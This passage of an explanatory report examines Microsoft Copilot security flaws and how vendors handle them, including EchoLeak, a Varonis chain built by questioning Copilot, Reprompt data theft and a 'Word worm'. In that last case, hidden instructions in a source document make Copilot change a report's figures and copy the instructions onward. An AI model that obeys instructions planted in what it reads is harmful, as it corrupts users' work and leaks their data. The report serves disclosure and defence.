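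Russell tested the same methods on Claude, which refused all of them. This suggests that a vendor can prevent much of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that doing so would protect anyone.

Microsoft's position is reasonable for each finding on its own, but small failures can become steps in a larger attack. In EchoLeak, an overlooked link format that might have looked trivial if reported alone helped an attacker steal data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a similar case from August 2026. Researchers at the security company Varonis questioned Copilot about itself and used what they learned to build a chain of flaws that leaked sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers. A rule based on impact covers a completed chain but gives researchers little reason to report the first step.

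### How long repairs take

No vendor appears to publish repair times or rejection rates for each type of AI flaw. Dates are available for a few Copilot flaws that Microsoft accepted.

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| Reprompt, which steals data after one click | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days |
| Self-copying instructions in Word | 6 March 2026 | Not fully repaired by 28 July 2026 | At least 144 days |

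The Reprompt dates come from Red Hot Cyber. These three cases can't show whether an accepted label speeds up repairs, because they received unusual publicity and there are no matching dates for rejected reports. The Word flaw does show that acceptance doesn't guarantee a repair.

En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), by Håkon Måløy, explains how the Copilot "Word worm" works. An employee uses a downloaded market analysis as source material for a financial report, unaware that it contains hidden instructions. Copilot follows them, changes figures in the report, and copies the instructions into the new file. A colleague who later uses that report as a source can spread them further. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, reports that two fixes failed to close the underlying flaw.

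Microsoft confirmed the behaviour within 25 days and released a new editing mode three days later. Testing on 9 April confirmed that the new mode stopped Måløy's original prompt, but Måløy got a different prompt to work the same day. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack on the newer GPT-5.6.

Both changes still relied on the model to tell the employee's request apart from text in the source document. A boundary record would list the content–agent boundary with an insufficient check, which would be a reason to limit what a source document can change. For example, Word could remove hidden text before Copilot reads a file and ask the employee to approve any change to existing figures. But an instruction in plain view could still get through, and employees often want a source document to change the figures in their report. Microsoft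 hasn't reported testing either control against this attack, so there is no evidence yet that they would have worked better.
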